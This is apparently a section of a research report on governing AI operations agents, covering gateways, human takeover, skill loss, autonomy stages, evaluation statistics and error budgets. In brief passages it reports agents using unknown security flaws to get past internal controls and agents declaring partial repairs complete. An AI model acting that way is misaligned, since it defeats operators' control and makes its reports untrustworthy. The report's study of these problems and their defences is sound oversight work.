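*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends sorting actions in advance by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Bindschaedler's gateway blocks actions it classes as irreversible, including payments and messages to users, unless an operator authorises them separately. Few designs go this far, and *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covers.

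A service can also stay broken after every setting is back to normal, so an agent that can only undo the original change may be unable to finish the repair. In the metastable failures that Clark and colleagues built into SREGym, retries keep the system overloaded after the original trouble has passed. In AWS's outage, DynamoDB's errors ended at 2:40 a.m., but AWS reports load-balancer errors from 5:30 a.m. until 2:09 p.m. AWS temporarily limited launches of new cloud servers to help the remaining systems recover.

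### When harm depends on context

The effects of a restart command depend on which service it restarts. In records from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that a restart affects a median of eight services and as many as 177. Always allowing restarts is too loose a rule for the most connected services, but banning them entirely would stop the agent from making many simple repairs.

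Fixed rules can take context into account if someone has identified what to measure. The capacity check on a drain, for example, is a fixed rule whose result differs between night and the daily peak. Bindschaedler's gateway uses request traces to identify which services depend on each other, and drains traffic from the most connected ones before restarting them. But if the system records only half of the traces, the gateway detects only 46% of the connections and may treat a risky restart as isolated.

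In Bindschaedler's simulation, the seven permitted actions still caused harm in 24% of incidents, and adding a second model to review each plan cut this to 4%. The exact figures are doubtful, because Bindschaedler calibrated the simulation to agents' behaviour and assumed the worst about how failures spread. But the drop suggests that a permitted action can still be wrong for the situation, and that a reviewer can catch some of these cases. Because the reviewer is also a model and may miss the same problems as the agent, the gateway's fixed limits should still apply to plans the reviewer approves.

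Google lowers the agent's autonomy as risk rises. An agent may be allowed to drain cells alone (L3), but if Actus finds a high risk score or something abnormal in production, it treats the request as L2 and asks an engineer. This keeps routine repairs fast without requiring the team to list every dangerous situation in advance. The approach still depends on the score reflecting the danger, and Google doesn't explain how it calculates the score or where it sets the threshold.

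The method also sends engineers the most requests when they are busiest. Suppose agents normally make 10 requests an hour and one needs approval. During a large outage they make 40, and half need approval because the risk is higher. If each takes three minutes to review, one engineer spends the whole hour on approvals. The engineer will either review them badly or leave repairs waiting.

For some changes, the gateway can apply them gradually instead of waiting for approval. It could move a fifth of the failing cell's traffic, wait two minutes, and continue only if the other cells stay healthy. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes in a similar way, with automatic rollback if health measures worsen. Moving the traffic in five steps adds eight minutes to the drain but can reveal a capacity problem that neither the agent nor the gateway predicted. This approach doesn't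 suit changes that take effect all at once, such as deleting a database, or changes whose harm takes longer than two minutes to appear.

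## Keeping engineers able to take over

An emergency stop prevents agents from making further changes, but an engineer must then fix the outage. Suppose the shop's agent has handled nearly every incident for a year, then fails to fix the checkout and pages the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. The engineer has a working account, the stop control and the authority to overrule the agent, but last diagnosed an outage eight months ago. The agent has already tried three changes, and the engineer doesn't know which are still in place. The fault is also harder than most, because the agent fixes the ordinary ones itself.

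The engineer has become less able to use their permissions over the past year, but an audit of the shop's controls would find nothing wrong because the permissions themselves haven't changed.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The human operator keeps whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.
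2. The operator's new job is to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised control of the process and enough knowledge to diagnose it.
3. Both fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching, the first kind of operator may have turned into the second.
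4. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information.
5. Operators take over when something is wrong, and often when it is unusual. They need more skill than normal at the moment when they have less.

The better the automation works, the less practice its operators get. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

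Watching the automation does not replace this practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not stay focused on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Having them keep a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the checkout service leaks memory, the shop's agent might restart it every night, then every six hours, then every hour. Customers notice nothing until restarts stop working, and by then the leak is much worse. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously. The shop could follow this advice by alerting an engineer when the agent makes the same repair three times in a week.

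Not all of this applies to software, since engineers don't need a pilot's fine timing and can often restore an old version while they think. The argument about knowledge applies better. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how an engineer who has seen a type of fault before recognises it and checks the likely cause directly, while a newcomer has to reason from first principles. It also names gaps in this knowledge as a leading cause of slow mitigation.

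Engineers used to gain some of that knowledge by writing the software, but they may now be learning less this way too. In Stack Overflow's *Observability and human intuition in an AI world* (2026), Spiros Xanthos, founder of Resolve AI, argues that AI coding produces more code and leaves people with less intuition about it. Xanthos sells operations agents, but his claim is plausible.

Bainbridge also cites evidence that automation can help in an emergency. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think. An agent that gathers logs while an engineer works out what is wrong could have the same benefit.

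### Whether agents should answer alerts first

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, wants agents to answer every alert and call a person only for problems they can't solve, with the evidence already assembled. He argues that many alerts need someone to read the telemetry and decide that nothing is wrong. Until recently only a person could do that, so teams set few alerts to spare their engineers. With agents, they could run thousands of checks and catch small problems early. When an agent finds a cause, it should write the fix as a pull request for an engineer to approve or reject. Tane discloses that he has founded a company, Polylane, on this idea.

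The case for letting engineers sleep is strong, and Salesforce's trial of an operations agent suggests that many calls to them are avoidable. But Tane's plan has people judge decisions they no longer make and solve the cases the automation can't, which is the work Bainbridge warned about. Tane does not explain how they would stay good at either task.

Tane suggests a trial that any team can run. The team picks the alert that everyone dismisses without reading and gives an agent read access to the telemetry. The agent posts its conclusion before an engineer looks, and for two weeks the team counts how often the engineer reaches a different one. The trial is safe and takes little effort, but it tests the agent on the easiest alert the team has. The engineers also see the agent's answer first, so some will simply agree with it. They should write down their own conclusion before reading the agent's,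 and the team should repeat the trial on alerts that usually indicate a real problem.

Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about complex ones where the agent tries a fix without calling anybody and makes the problem worse. People then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done, possibly while the agents are still making changes. If nobody knows which of three changes took effect, the system could be in any of eight states.

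Hochstein adds that engineers can usually predict a colleague's actions but not an agent's. He cites OpenAI's account of agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal controls. He doubts that better models will be easier to predict.

The two disagree mainly about whether an agent will ask for help when it needs to. The test results favour Hochstein. Agents in Incident-Arena usually declared the job complete when they had made only part of the fix, and an agent that treats a job as complete has no reason to call anyone. In SREGym, Stratus made several repair attempts, on average, after a wrong diagnosis. But Hochstein's full scenario is a prediction, and he gives no example of an operations agent causing it. The nearest case in this report involved conventional automation. AWS's failover system removed working equipment, and engineers had to switch the system off.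 Undo, narrow permissions and a single gateway would make such an incident less likely, and Hochstein doesn't discuss them.

### What Google and Anthropic engineers expect

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take a third position, arguing that artificially preserving manual intervention skills is "counterproductive" when those skills can't scale. They say Google's engineers should instead design the agents' limits, supply expert examples for testing them, and govern how they behave.

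This is convincing for some skills. Engineers don't need to remember the exact command for draining a cell if the gateway writes it. But they still need to know whether to drain the cell, and an engineer who designs a capacity check needs that knowledge as much as one who responds to the alert. Bainbridge argues that people acquire such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they retain little from classroom teaching alone.

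Google's scheme still depends on these skills. At L3, people handle the hardest incidents, which are new situations that need several steps. The tests of whether an agent is ready also compare it with examples verified by human experts. Google collects many of these examples when an engineer declares an incident mitigated and accepts, corrects or rejects a suggested record of what fixed it. If agents handle most incidents, fewer engineers will have the experience to correct that record. Google's position would be consistent at L4, where agents manage the whole incident, but Google has not reached L4 for everything.

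Another answer, from Malik, is to write the knowledge down. Azure's network playbooks now contain what only senior engineers used to know, so less of it is lost when they leave. Written procedures also accounted for much of the time Meta saved with Diviner. But procedures can't cover every failure. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't address.

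Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, has used Claude in real incidents. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he says that it can't replace the people on call, though he hopes it eventually will. He finds it superhuman at collecting evidence. One New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a burst of server errors and found about 200 accounts each sending exactly 22 images. It traced them to a batch of about 4,000 accounts created at a steady rate and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a software bug and not contacted the fraud team.

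Claude is much worse at telling causes from effects. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results to avoid repeating work. When they lose the cache, requests roughly double and errors appear at the same moment. Given the graph, Claude recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He recognises the pattern from experience, but he expects a new colleague would believe Claude.

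Palcuie calls his main concern the learning problem. If Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback that works, the engineer who approved it may have learned nothing. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they would have trained on, and senior engineers have less reason to fix underlying causes because the failures no longer wake them.

This loss of skill happens even at L2, where a person approves every change, so an approval gate alone does not preserve skill. A read-only agent can have the same effect because, as Bainbridge notes, an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice at thinking the problem through. The engineers on a panel described in jedi.be's *DevOps Modernization* (2026) wanted AI to help people decide faster first and automate repairs later. That order lowers the risk of a bad change, but engineers could still lose practice at diagnosis.

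Palcuie also describes a case that suggests the opposite. A teammate who had been there for two or three months, with no on-call training, gave Claude the logs of a crashing service and found the exact line of code before Palcuie, an expert, had read two pages. The story doesn't show whether the teammate could have found that line alone, or could find the next one.

### Measured skill loss

No published study seems to measure whether operations engineers get worse at diagnosis after working with agents. D'Antonio and Xie studied eight on-call engineers, but they measured ticket times and the runbook's text and never tested the engineers without the assistant. The best evidence comes from other professions.

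The most direct studies concern colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. If routine AI use caused the drop, it made doctors about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma unaided.

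The study was not randomized, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Computer scientist Venet Osmani told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and that the extra workload could explain the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

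| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their rate afterwards was higher than at the start, but almost all of that difference disappears when Pedersen and colleagues account for which doctor did each colonoscopy. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error covers everything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. That range narrowly excludes a loss as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different things.

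The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it seems. AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have masked a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. An on-call engineer whose agent does the whole investigation hands over much more of the work than a doctor who still examines every image.

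Learning with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI later performed better than those taught conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises the main evidence for programmers, a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin. They asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar code library and gave some of them AI. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster, and it scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose how to use it, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

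This trial measured how well people learned something new, which is closer to a junior engineer's position than a senior one's. It doesn't show that experts forget what they know. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly says that the wider set of recent experiments does not establish lasting skill loss.

Randomised trials outside these professions have produced conflicting results, apparently because people use AI differently. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 191 people solved fraction problems with an assistant that gave answers on request, then lost access to it. They did worse on the remaining problems than 163 people who had worked alone throughout. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later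 unaided scores. Most of that gain lasted at least a week. The gain was largest among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had the assistant write their text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that continued use wears down people's ability to oversee them. This worry is reasonable, but the size of the effect in operations is unknown. The trials suggest that an easy precaution is for engineers to form their own theory and ask the agent to explain its evidence before they accept its answer. This would waste time during a severe outage, so it suits minor incidents.

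### When the model provider is down

Most operations agents depend on a model that another company runs. If that company has an outage, the teams using its model lose their agents, and their engineers can't prevent it. Palcuie's team faces an extreme version of this problem because it has to fix Claude outages without Claude's help.

*Life comes at you fast*, another post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, reports that an Anthropic incident of about an hour and a half lowered Claude Code's availability over 60 days to "one nine", meaning between 90% and 99%. Its availability over 90 days was still two nines, or at least 99%. These figures imply between about 14 and 22 hours of downtime in the 60 days. Claude Code is a coding tool, and the service that an operations agent calls may have different availability.

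If provider outages are unrelated to the shop's own, 99% availability means the agent will be unavailable for about one incident in 100. Suppose the agent alone ends an outage in 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, and engineers who are out of practice take two hours. The average outage rises only from 20 minutes to 21, but each two-hour outage uses almost three months of error budget at a 99.9% target.

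The shop and its agent may also fail for the same reason. The shop and its model provider could depend on the same cloud region, or the agent might reach the live systems through the network that has failed. If the agent is missing for one outage in ten, the average becomes 30 minutes, and the agent is most likely to be missing during the largest outages. A team should therefore list everything the agent needs to run and check which items its own service also needs.

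A second model provider removes some of this risk, but the team has to test the agent on the other model too, because models fail in different ways, and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. Keeping tested scripts and runbooks where engineers can reach them when the main systems are down takes less work.

An agent can help write those runbooks. In the second phase of their study, D'Antonio and Xie had an agent point out what the runbook had lacked for each closed ticket, and engineers decided what to add. People can read the resulting runbook without the agent. Its length doesn't show whether the agent's comments helped, because it had already grown from about 61,000 words to 76,000 in the first phase, before the comments began, and longer text isn't always more useful. D'Antonio and Xie found no clear improvement in how well organised the runbook was, and it scored slightly lower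 on their rough measure of specificity.

### Practising without the agent

Bainbridge's first remedy is to have operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. An operations team can similarly reserve some incidents for people. Suppose the shop has 10 incidents a month and engineers handle one without the agent. Using the earlier stage times, that incident lasts 60 minutes instead of 20. If the service were completely down, the extra 40 minutes would use nearly all of the month's error budget. If only 5% of requests were failing, the extra time would use as much of the budget as two minutes of full downtime. The team should choose incidents that harm few customers, though these may be the easier ones.

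The agent can investigate in the background while the engineer works. If the engineer has no answer after 15 minutes, they can see the agent's findings, and the incident lasts about 45 minutes. The team can compare the two diagnoses afterwards and record which was right.

If a team of eight handles one incident a month by hand, each engineer gets little practice, with only one or two incidents a year. A smaller rota gives each engineer more practice, and Palcuie adds that people who expect to get the next alert themselves work harder to prevent it. Fatigue limits how small the rota can be. According to LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026), Google's SRE teams aim to keep on-call work to 25% of each engineer's time, so a continuous rota needs at least four people. With four, each would handle three incidents a year.

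Drills can supply the rest of the practice. The team breaks a test copy of the system, much as Clark and colleagues do in SREGym, and an engineer repairs it without the agent. For eight engineers, two hours each per quarter comes to 64 hours a year, plus time to prepare the faults and maintain the copy. Bainbridge notes that a simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, while training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Most on-call work depends more on understanding how the system behaves than on reacting fast.

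Engineers can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends practising general strategies on faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. The shop's drills could include a failing disk or a retry storm, which agents handled badly in SREGym. During drills, the shop should also remove any dashboards and summaries that the agent produces, since engineers who are used to them may struggle without them.

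Secretly making the agent fail is a bad way to keep people alert. Bainbridge warns that operators who see more computer failures stop trusting the system. A team that plants mistakes in approval requests should at least tell its engineers that it does this, but not when.

### Taking over in the middle of an incident

The agent also needs a rule for when to call someone, and software should enforce it because the agent may classify a failed repair as successful. In the earlier example, the agent's first attempt ends 20 minutes into the outage. If the gateway calls an engineer as soon as that attempt fails, the engineer arrives at minute 30. If the agent first makes three more 15-minute attempts, the engineer arrives at minute 75 and may find four sets of changes.

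Stopping after one attempt would be too strict, since Stratus solved far more problems when it could undo a failed attempt and try again. A reasonable compromise is to call the engineer after the first failure and let the agent keep trying reversible changes until the engineer takes over. The agent should stop sooner if errors rise after one of its changes. This approach will sometimes wake an engineer for an incident that the agent fixes on its second attempt.

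When the engineer arrives, the gateway should withdraw the agent's permission to make changes, so that the two don't work against each other. The agent can still answer questions. The engineer then needs to know what it has done, and a short record is more useful than a long conversation:

| Time | Change | Result | Still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:05 | Added four checkout servers | Failures continued | Yes |
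| 03:20 | Restored the previous checkout version | Failures continued | Yes |
| 03:35 | Raised the database's connection limit | Product pages slowed | On one of two database copies |

An engineer would probably have missed the third row. The gateway should produce this record from its own trace, because the agent's explanation may be wrong. This takes little extra work once the gateway exists. The agent's theory should go below the facts, so that the engineer is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

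Anthropic's engineers use Claude for a related job, the handover between shifts. Claude summarizes 200 to 400 messages from a shared channel in a paragraph with links. Palcuie calls this probably the least complicated benefit they get from AI. The summaries depend on whoever is on call continuing to write down each step in the channel.

A timed takeover drill tests all of this together. It starts partway through an incident, with several of the agent's changes in place and at least one of them wrong. The trainer withdraws the agent and measures how long the engineer takes to state correctly what is broken and which changes remain, and then how long the service takes to recover. This is close to the situation Hochstein fears, but no customers are affected. If eight engineers each do one drill per quarter, the team gets 32 results a year. As with repair times, that is enough to detect a doubling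 in takeover time, but not a 10% increase.

The result also shows which failures people can't handle. If a takeover needs at least eight minutes and a fault can spread through the whole shop in two, practice won't help, and engineers have to prepare an automatic response. If nobody can make that response reliable and a failure would do too much damage, Bainbridge advises against building the system.

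## Widening or withdrawing the agent's autonomy

A team can give an agent more freedom, one step at a time, if its engineers can take over from the agent. The shop could do this in four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the team must see before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigates recorded incidents it has not seen before | It names the right cause and the exact change, gives the same answer on repeated runs, and leaves false alarms alone |
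| Run beside engineers | Investigates live incidents and records the change it would make, which engineers see only after choosing their own | Its choices are as good as theirs, arrive soon enough to help, and include calls for help when it is unsure |
| Propose | Sends each change to an engineer for approval | Enough correct proposals for the risk involved, repairs that last, and a working undo and emergency stop |
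| Act alone | Makes one kind of change under fixed conditions | A good record on that kind of change before the team adds another |

For the last stage, the shop might start with rollbacks, outside peak hours, of checkout releases that are less than an hour old and did not change how the shop stores orders. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a separate record for each kind of action, because hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace a live system's passwords.

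When the agent proposes a different change from the engineer's, the first two stages can't show whether the agent's change would have worked. If the engineer rolled back a release and the agent proposed adding servers, the team has to try the agent's change on a test copy of the system.

At the approval stage, the team should record every proposal, including those that engineers rejected, edited or left unanswered. If an engineer corrects the version number in every proposed rollback before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent acting alone would have used the wrong version every time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a suggested threshold of about 95% of proposals approved without edits, but notes that no measurement supports it.

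Some vendors advise stopping at the stage where a person approves each action. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a guide to its Azure SRE Agent, lists this mode as best for production systems and critical infrastructure.

### Google's evaluation process

Google bases its tests on records of how engineers handled real incidents. Its IRM-Analyzer software reads chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, then assembles a timeline of what the engineers suspected, checked and changed. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it, the resulting data comes in three grades:

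- **Bronze:** a program labels the incident using rules of thumb.
- **Silver:** a program produces the label, and Google uses gold data to calibrate how much confidence the label deserves.
- **Gold:** a human expert has verified the label.

Errors in program-generated labels distort an agent's score. If 10% of the bronze labels are wrong, an agent that is always right scores only 90%, while an agent that makes the same mistakes as the labelling program scores higher than it should. Google's experts therefore check a sample that covers different kinds of incident, and their answers show how far to trust the silver labels.

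Google's nightly tests use a changing set of recent incidents, and an agent's final action must match the gold data exactly. "Roll back the release" gets no credit unless the agent names the right program and version. Google measures both precision (the share of the agent's proposed actions that are right) and recall (the share of the needed actions that it finds). Precision matters more for an agent that acts alone, because it can pass incidents it doesn't understand to an engineer. Exact matching can be too harsh, though, because an incident may have two good fixes and the gold data usually contains only one.

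After a failure, the language model that grades the agent's reasoning also writes a critique and files a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. Such a judge makes mistakes, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how those mistakes bias a score. If the judge accepts 90% of sound investigations but also 30% of unsound ones, an agent whose investigations are sound half the time scores 60%, which is 10 points too high. An agent whose investigations are sound 95% of the time scores 87%, which is 8 points too low.

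Expert labels make it possible to correct this. The team gives the judge some investigations that experts have already graded, measures its two acceptance rates, and calculates:

true share = (judge's score − share of unsound work accepted) ÷ (share of sound work accepted − share of unsound work accepted)

For the weak agent, this is (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the margin of error to about 5 points either way takes around 200 expert-graded cases.

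A correction for an LLM judge's errors may not carry over from one model to another. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that judges could barely tell one model's right answers to biology questions from its wrong ones, but did much better with another model's answers. Using the same correction for both made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A team that changes its agent's model therefore needs some new expert labels.

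Google lets an agent act alone only after "sustained, statistically significant" success on gold data. It doesn't publish the success rate it requires.

### How many clean cases are enough

A team that wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its agent's actions are wrong needs 299 independent cases in a row without an error. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of *n* correct actions in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. At 20 suitable incidents a month, collecting 299 cases takes 15 months.

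Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and shows how quickly testing becomes impractical for rare failures. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean cases, or about 12 and a half years at 20 cases a month.

If the agent makes one error, the trial has to be much longer. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 299 cases with no errors, but a 20% chance of completing them with at most one, so the team needs more cases to bring that chance back down to 5%.

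| Errors | Cases needed | Time at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 15 months |
| 1 | 473 | 24 months |
| 2 | 628 | 32 months |

A looser standard shortens the trial, but each error still increases the number of cases needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 cases if there are no errors, 77 if there is one and 105 if there are two.

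The team also has to choose the length of the trial in advance. If it plans for 299 cases and extends to 473 after an error, an agent with a 1% error rate has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%, because the agent gets two chances to pass. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance of a failure that testing has not yet revealed, and this limit stays valid however often the team checks it.

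Even a good agent can fail the trial. One that is wrong only 0.5% of the time has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. After a failed trial, the team can't yet rule out that the agent's error rate is above the limit, but the trial hasn't shown that it is.

The cases must also be independent. If 299 incidents come from only 30 underlying faults, and the agent always responds to the same fault in the same way, the team has only 30 independent cases. Thirty cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 9.5%.

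### Changes to the model or the system

A 15-month record is useful only if the agent and the systems it repairs stay much the same, which they rarely do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a record describes one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, so changing any of them puts the agent's reliability in question again. The same applies to changes in the live system. If the shop moves its orders to a new database, its past rollbacks are little evidence of whether the next one will be safe.

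Even a small change to an agent can have unexpected effects. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes how the monitoring company Datadog began giving its agent the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. This helped in the few cases the team had tested, but it also brought in irrelevant data and made other investigations worse. Datadog now replays its full set of past incidents every week. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the team tested it on the set within days and found that it improved some kinds of investigation and made others worse.

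Replays are the quickest way to compare an old model with a new one, because both face the same incidents. But telemetry expires, so a team has to save the data for a replay soon after the incident. Datadog's early replays contained only the data connected to the cause, which made the agent look better than it was in real investigations. Adding unrelated services and errors lowered the pass rate by about 11%. Datadog could no longer recover this missing data for many of the old replays, so it had to discard them, and its collection shrank by 35%.

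The answers also need checking. Datadog's agent helps write them from customers' feedback, and people review those with low confidence scores. This saves a lot of work, but if the agent missed a cause during the investigation, it may miss it again when writing the answer. A team should also hide the report on each replayed incident, because an agent that searches past incidents could find the answer there.

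Replaying a recorded incident tests the agent's diagnosis and its choice of action but not the result, because a recording can't react to a change. A test copy of the system with deliberate faults can react, but it contains only faults that somebody thought of. Neither can replace 299 varied live cases. Running one replay 299 times shows whether the agent is consistent on that incident, but not how it will handle the next one.

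After a model change, a sensible compromise is to replay the same incidents with the old and new models, examine every case where the results differ, and go back to requiring human approval of the agent's actions for a while. If the new model does at least as well on every incident, the approval period can be much shorter than the original trial.

### Smaller companies

Google has thousands of incidents to draw on, while the shop has about ten a month, of which perhaps two are failed releases. At that rate, the shop would need 12 and a half years to accumulate 299 rollbacks.

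Fortunately, 1% is not the right limit for every action. The earlier approval formula gives the error rate below which approval isn't worth the wait:

error rate = cost of the wait ÷ (share of errors that reviewers catch × loss from a wrong action)

The table uses the same figures as before: a wait that costs $10,000, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors.

| Loss from a wrong action | Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 20 a month | Time at 2 a month |
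|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | None | 0 | None | None |
| $100,000 | 16.7% | 17 | 1 month | 9 months |
| $500,000 | 3.3% | 89 | 5 months | Almost 4 years |
| $1.7 million | 1% | 299 | 15 months | 12.5 years |

In the first row, waiting does more harm than the worst outcome of a restart, so the shop doesn't need a trial to justify restarting. In the last two rows, the shop could never collect enough evidence before the model or the system changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reaches the same conclusion about rare, serious failures. Local records may not be able to justify giving the agent more autonomy over an action, even if every result so far has been clean.

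A small company therefore gains more from making mistakes cheaper than from running longer trials. If a reliable undo and a limit on the number of servers an action can affect cut the loss from a mistake from $500,000 to $100,000, the company needs 17 clean cases instead of 89. It can also ask its vendor for results from customers with similar systems, which would help it choose an agent but wouldn't cover its own permissions, data or unusual connections between services. Actions whose mistakes would still be expensive should continue to require approval.

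### What to watch after release

Once the agent acts alone, engineers no longer see each change beforehand, so the team needs other ways to notice if the agent's performance declines. Four measures cover most possible failures.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Faults that return within 30 days of the agent's fix | A rollback leaves the bug in place, so the delay may be the developers' |
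| Changes outside the incident | Differences in the system that the repair did not need | Someone else may have made them |
| Harm caused by the agent | Failures that start or increase after its change | The original fault may have been spreading anyway |
| Overrides | Changes that engineers stopped, reversed or redid | A fall may mean that engineers have stopped checking |

The team should divide each count by the number of changes the agent made, or a month with many changes will look worse than it was. It should also record problems discovered later under the change that caused them. If someone finds in June that a rollback in April removed a security patch, the team should correct April's record.

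Overrides are the hardest of the four to interpret. A reviewer can check them against ten randomly chosen changes a month, including ones that caused no complaints. If the reviewer finds errors that nobody overrode, a low override rate is not good evidence that the agent makes few errors.

### A separate error budget

A service's error budget counts failures regardless of their cause. In a month with few other failures, an agent could cause many before the service missed its target. A separate error budget for the agent limits the failures its own changes may cause.

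The shop can base the agent's share of the monthly allowance on how many checkouts would fail while the agent waited for approval. With two failed releases a month, a 10-minute wait for each and 30 failed checkouts a minute, that comes to 600. If the agent's mistakes cause fewer failed checkouts than that, requiring approval would not have reduced the total, even with perfect reviewers. The shop therefore gives the agent 600 of the 4,320 failed checkouts it allows each month.

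Only the failures the agent adds count against the 600. If 30 checkouts a minute are failing before the agent's change and 50 afterwards, 20 a minute count against the 600 until someone reverses the change. The original 30 count only against the service's overall budget. If they counted against the 600 too, the agent would look worst in the months with the most faulty releases, regardless of who wrote them.

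This budget measures failed requests and leaves out deleted backups, leaked passwords and double charges. The shop needs stricter rules for those.

### Returning to approval

The shop should write its rules before the agent first acts alone, when nobody has an outage to explain.

| What happens | What returns to approval |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its permitted scope, tries to get around the gateway, or destroys something nobody can restore | Every change |
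| The agent uses up its error budget | The kind of change that used most of it |
| Two of the last 50 changes of one kind were wrong | That kind of change |
| The team changes the model, or makes a major change to the agent's tools or the service | Every kind of change it could affect |

The third rule will sometimes withdraw autonomy from a good agent. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 9% chance of making two or more errors in 50 changes, compared with 72% for an agent with a 5% error rate. The shop can accept some false alarms because returning to approval adds minutes per incident, while ignoring a real decline could do far more harm. It therefore makes sense to require much less evidence to withdraw autonomy than to grant it.

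Suppose the shop's agent has rolled back 19 faulty releases on its own without a mistake. At 14:00, another faulty release causes 30 checkouts a minute to fail. The agent starts a rollback at 14:09, and the old version is running by 14:19. But the new release had changed how the shop stores orders, and the old version can't read the new format, so all 100 checkouts a minute now fail.

At 14:21, the gateway detects the increase, calls an engineer and begins to reinstall the newer version, which is back at 14:31. The engineer then switches off saved-card payments, and other customers can check out normally. The rollback caused 840 extra failures, at 70 a minute for 12 minutes. That exceeds the budget of 600, so the gateway automatically requires approval for further rollbacks. The agent can still investigate and restart single copies of the checkout service without approval.

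One error in 20 rollbacks doesn't show that the agent is unreliable, because the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The shop still needs to find the cause, which in this case was partly in the gateway. Rollbacks that affect stored data were supposed to need approval, but the gateway relied on developers to mark those releases, and nobody had marked this one.

The developers change the gateway so that it compares the two data formats itself. They test it on 50 old releases, including every one that changed stored data, and repeat the failed rollback on a test copy. The agent then handles the next few faulty releases with approval before it acts alone again. It doesn't have to start over, because its model has not changed and the 19 earlier rollbacks are still relevant. If the agent had misread the logs instead, a better gateway check would not be enough, and the shop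 should go back to replays.

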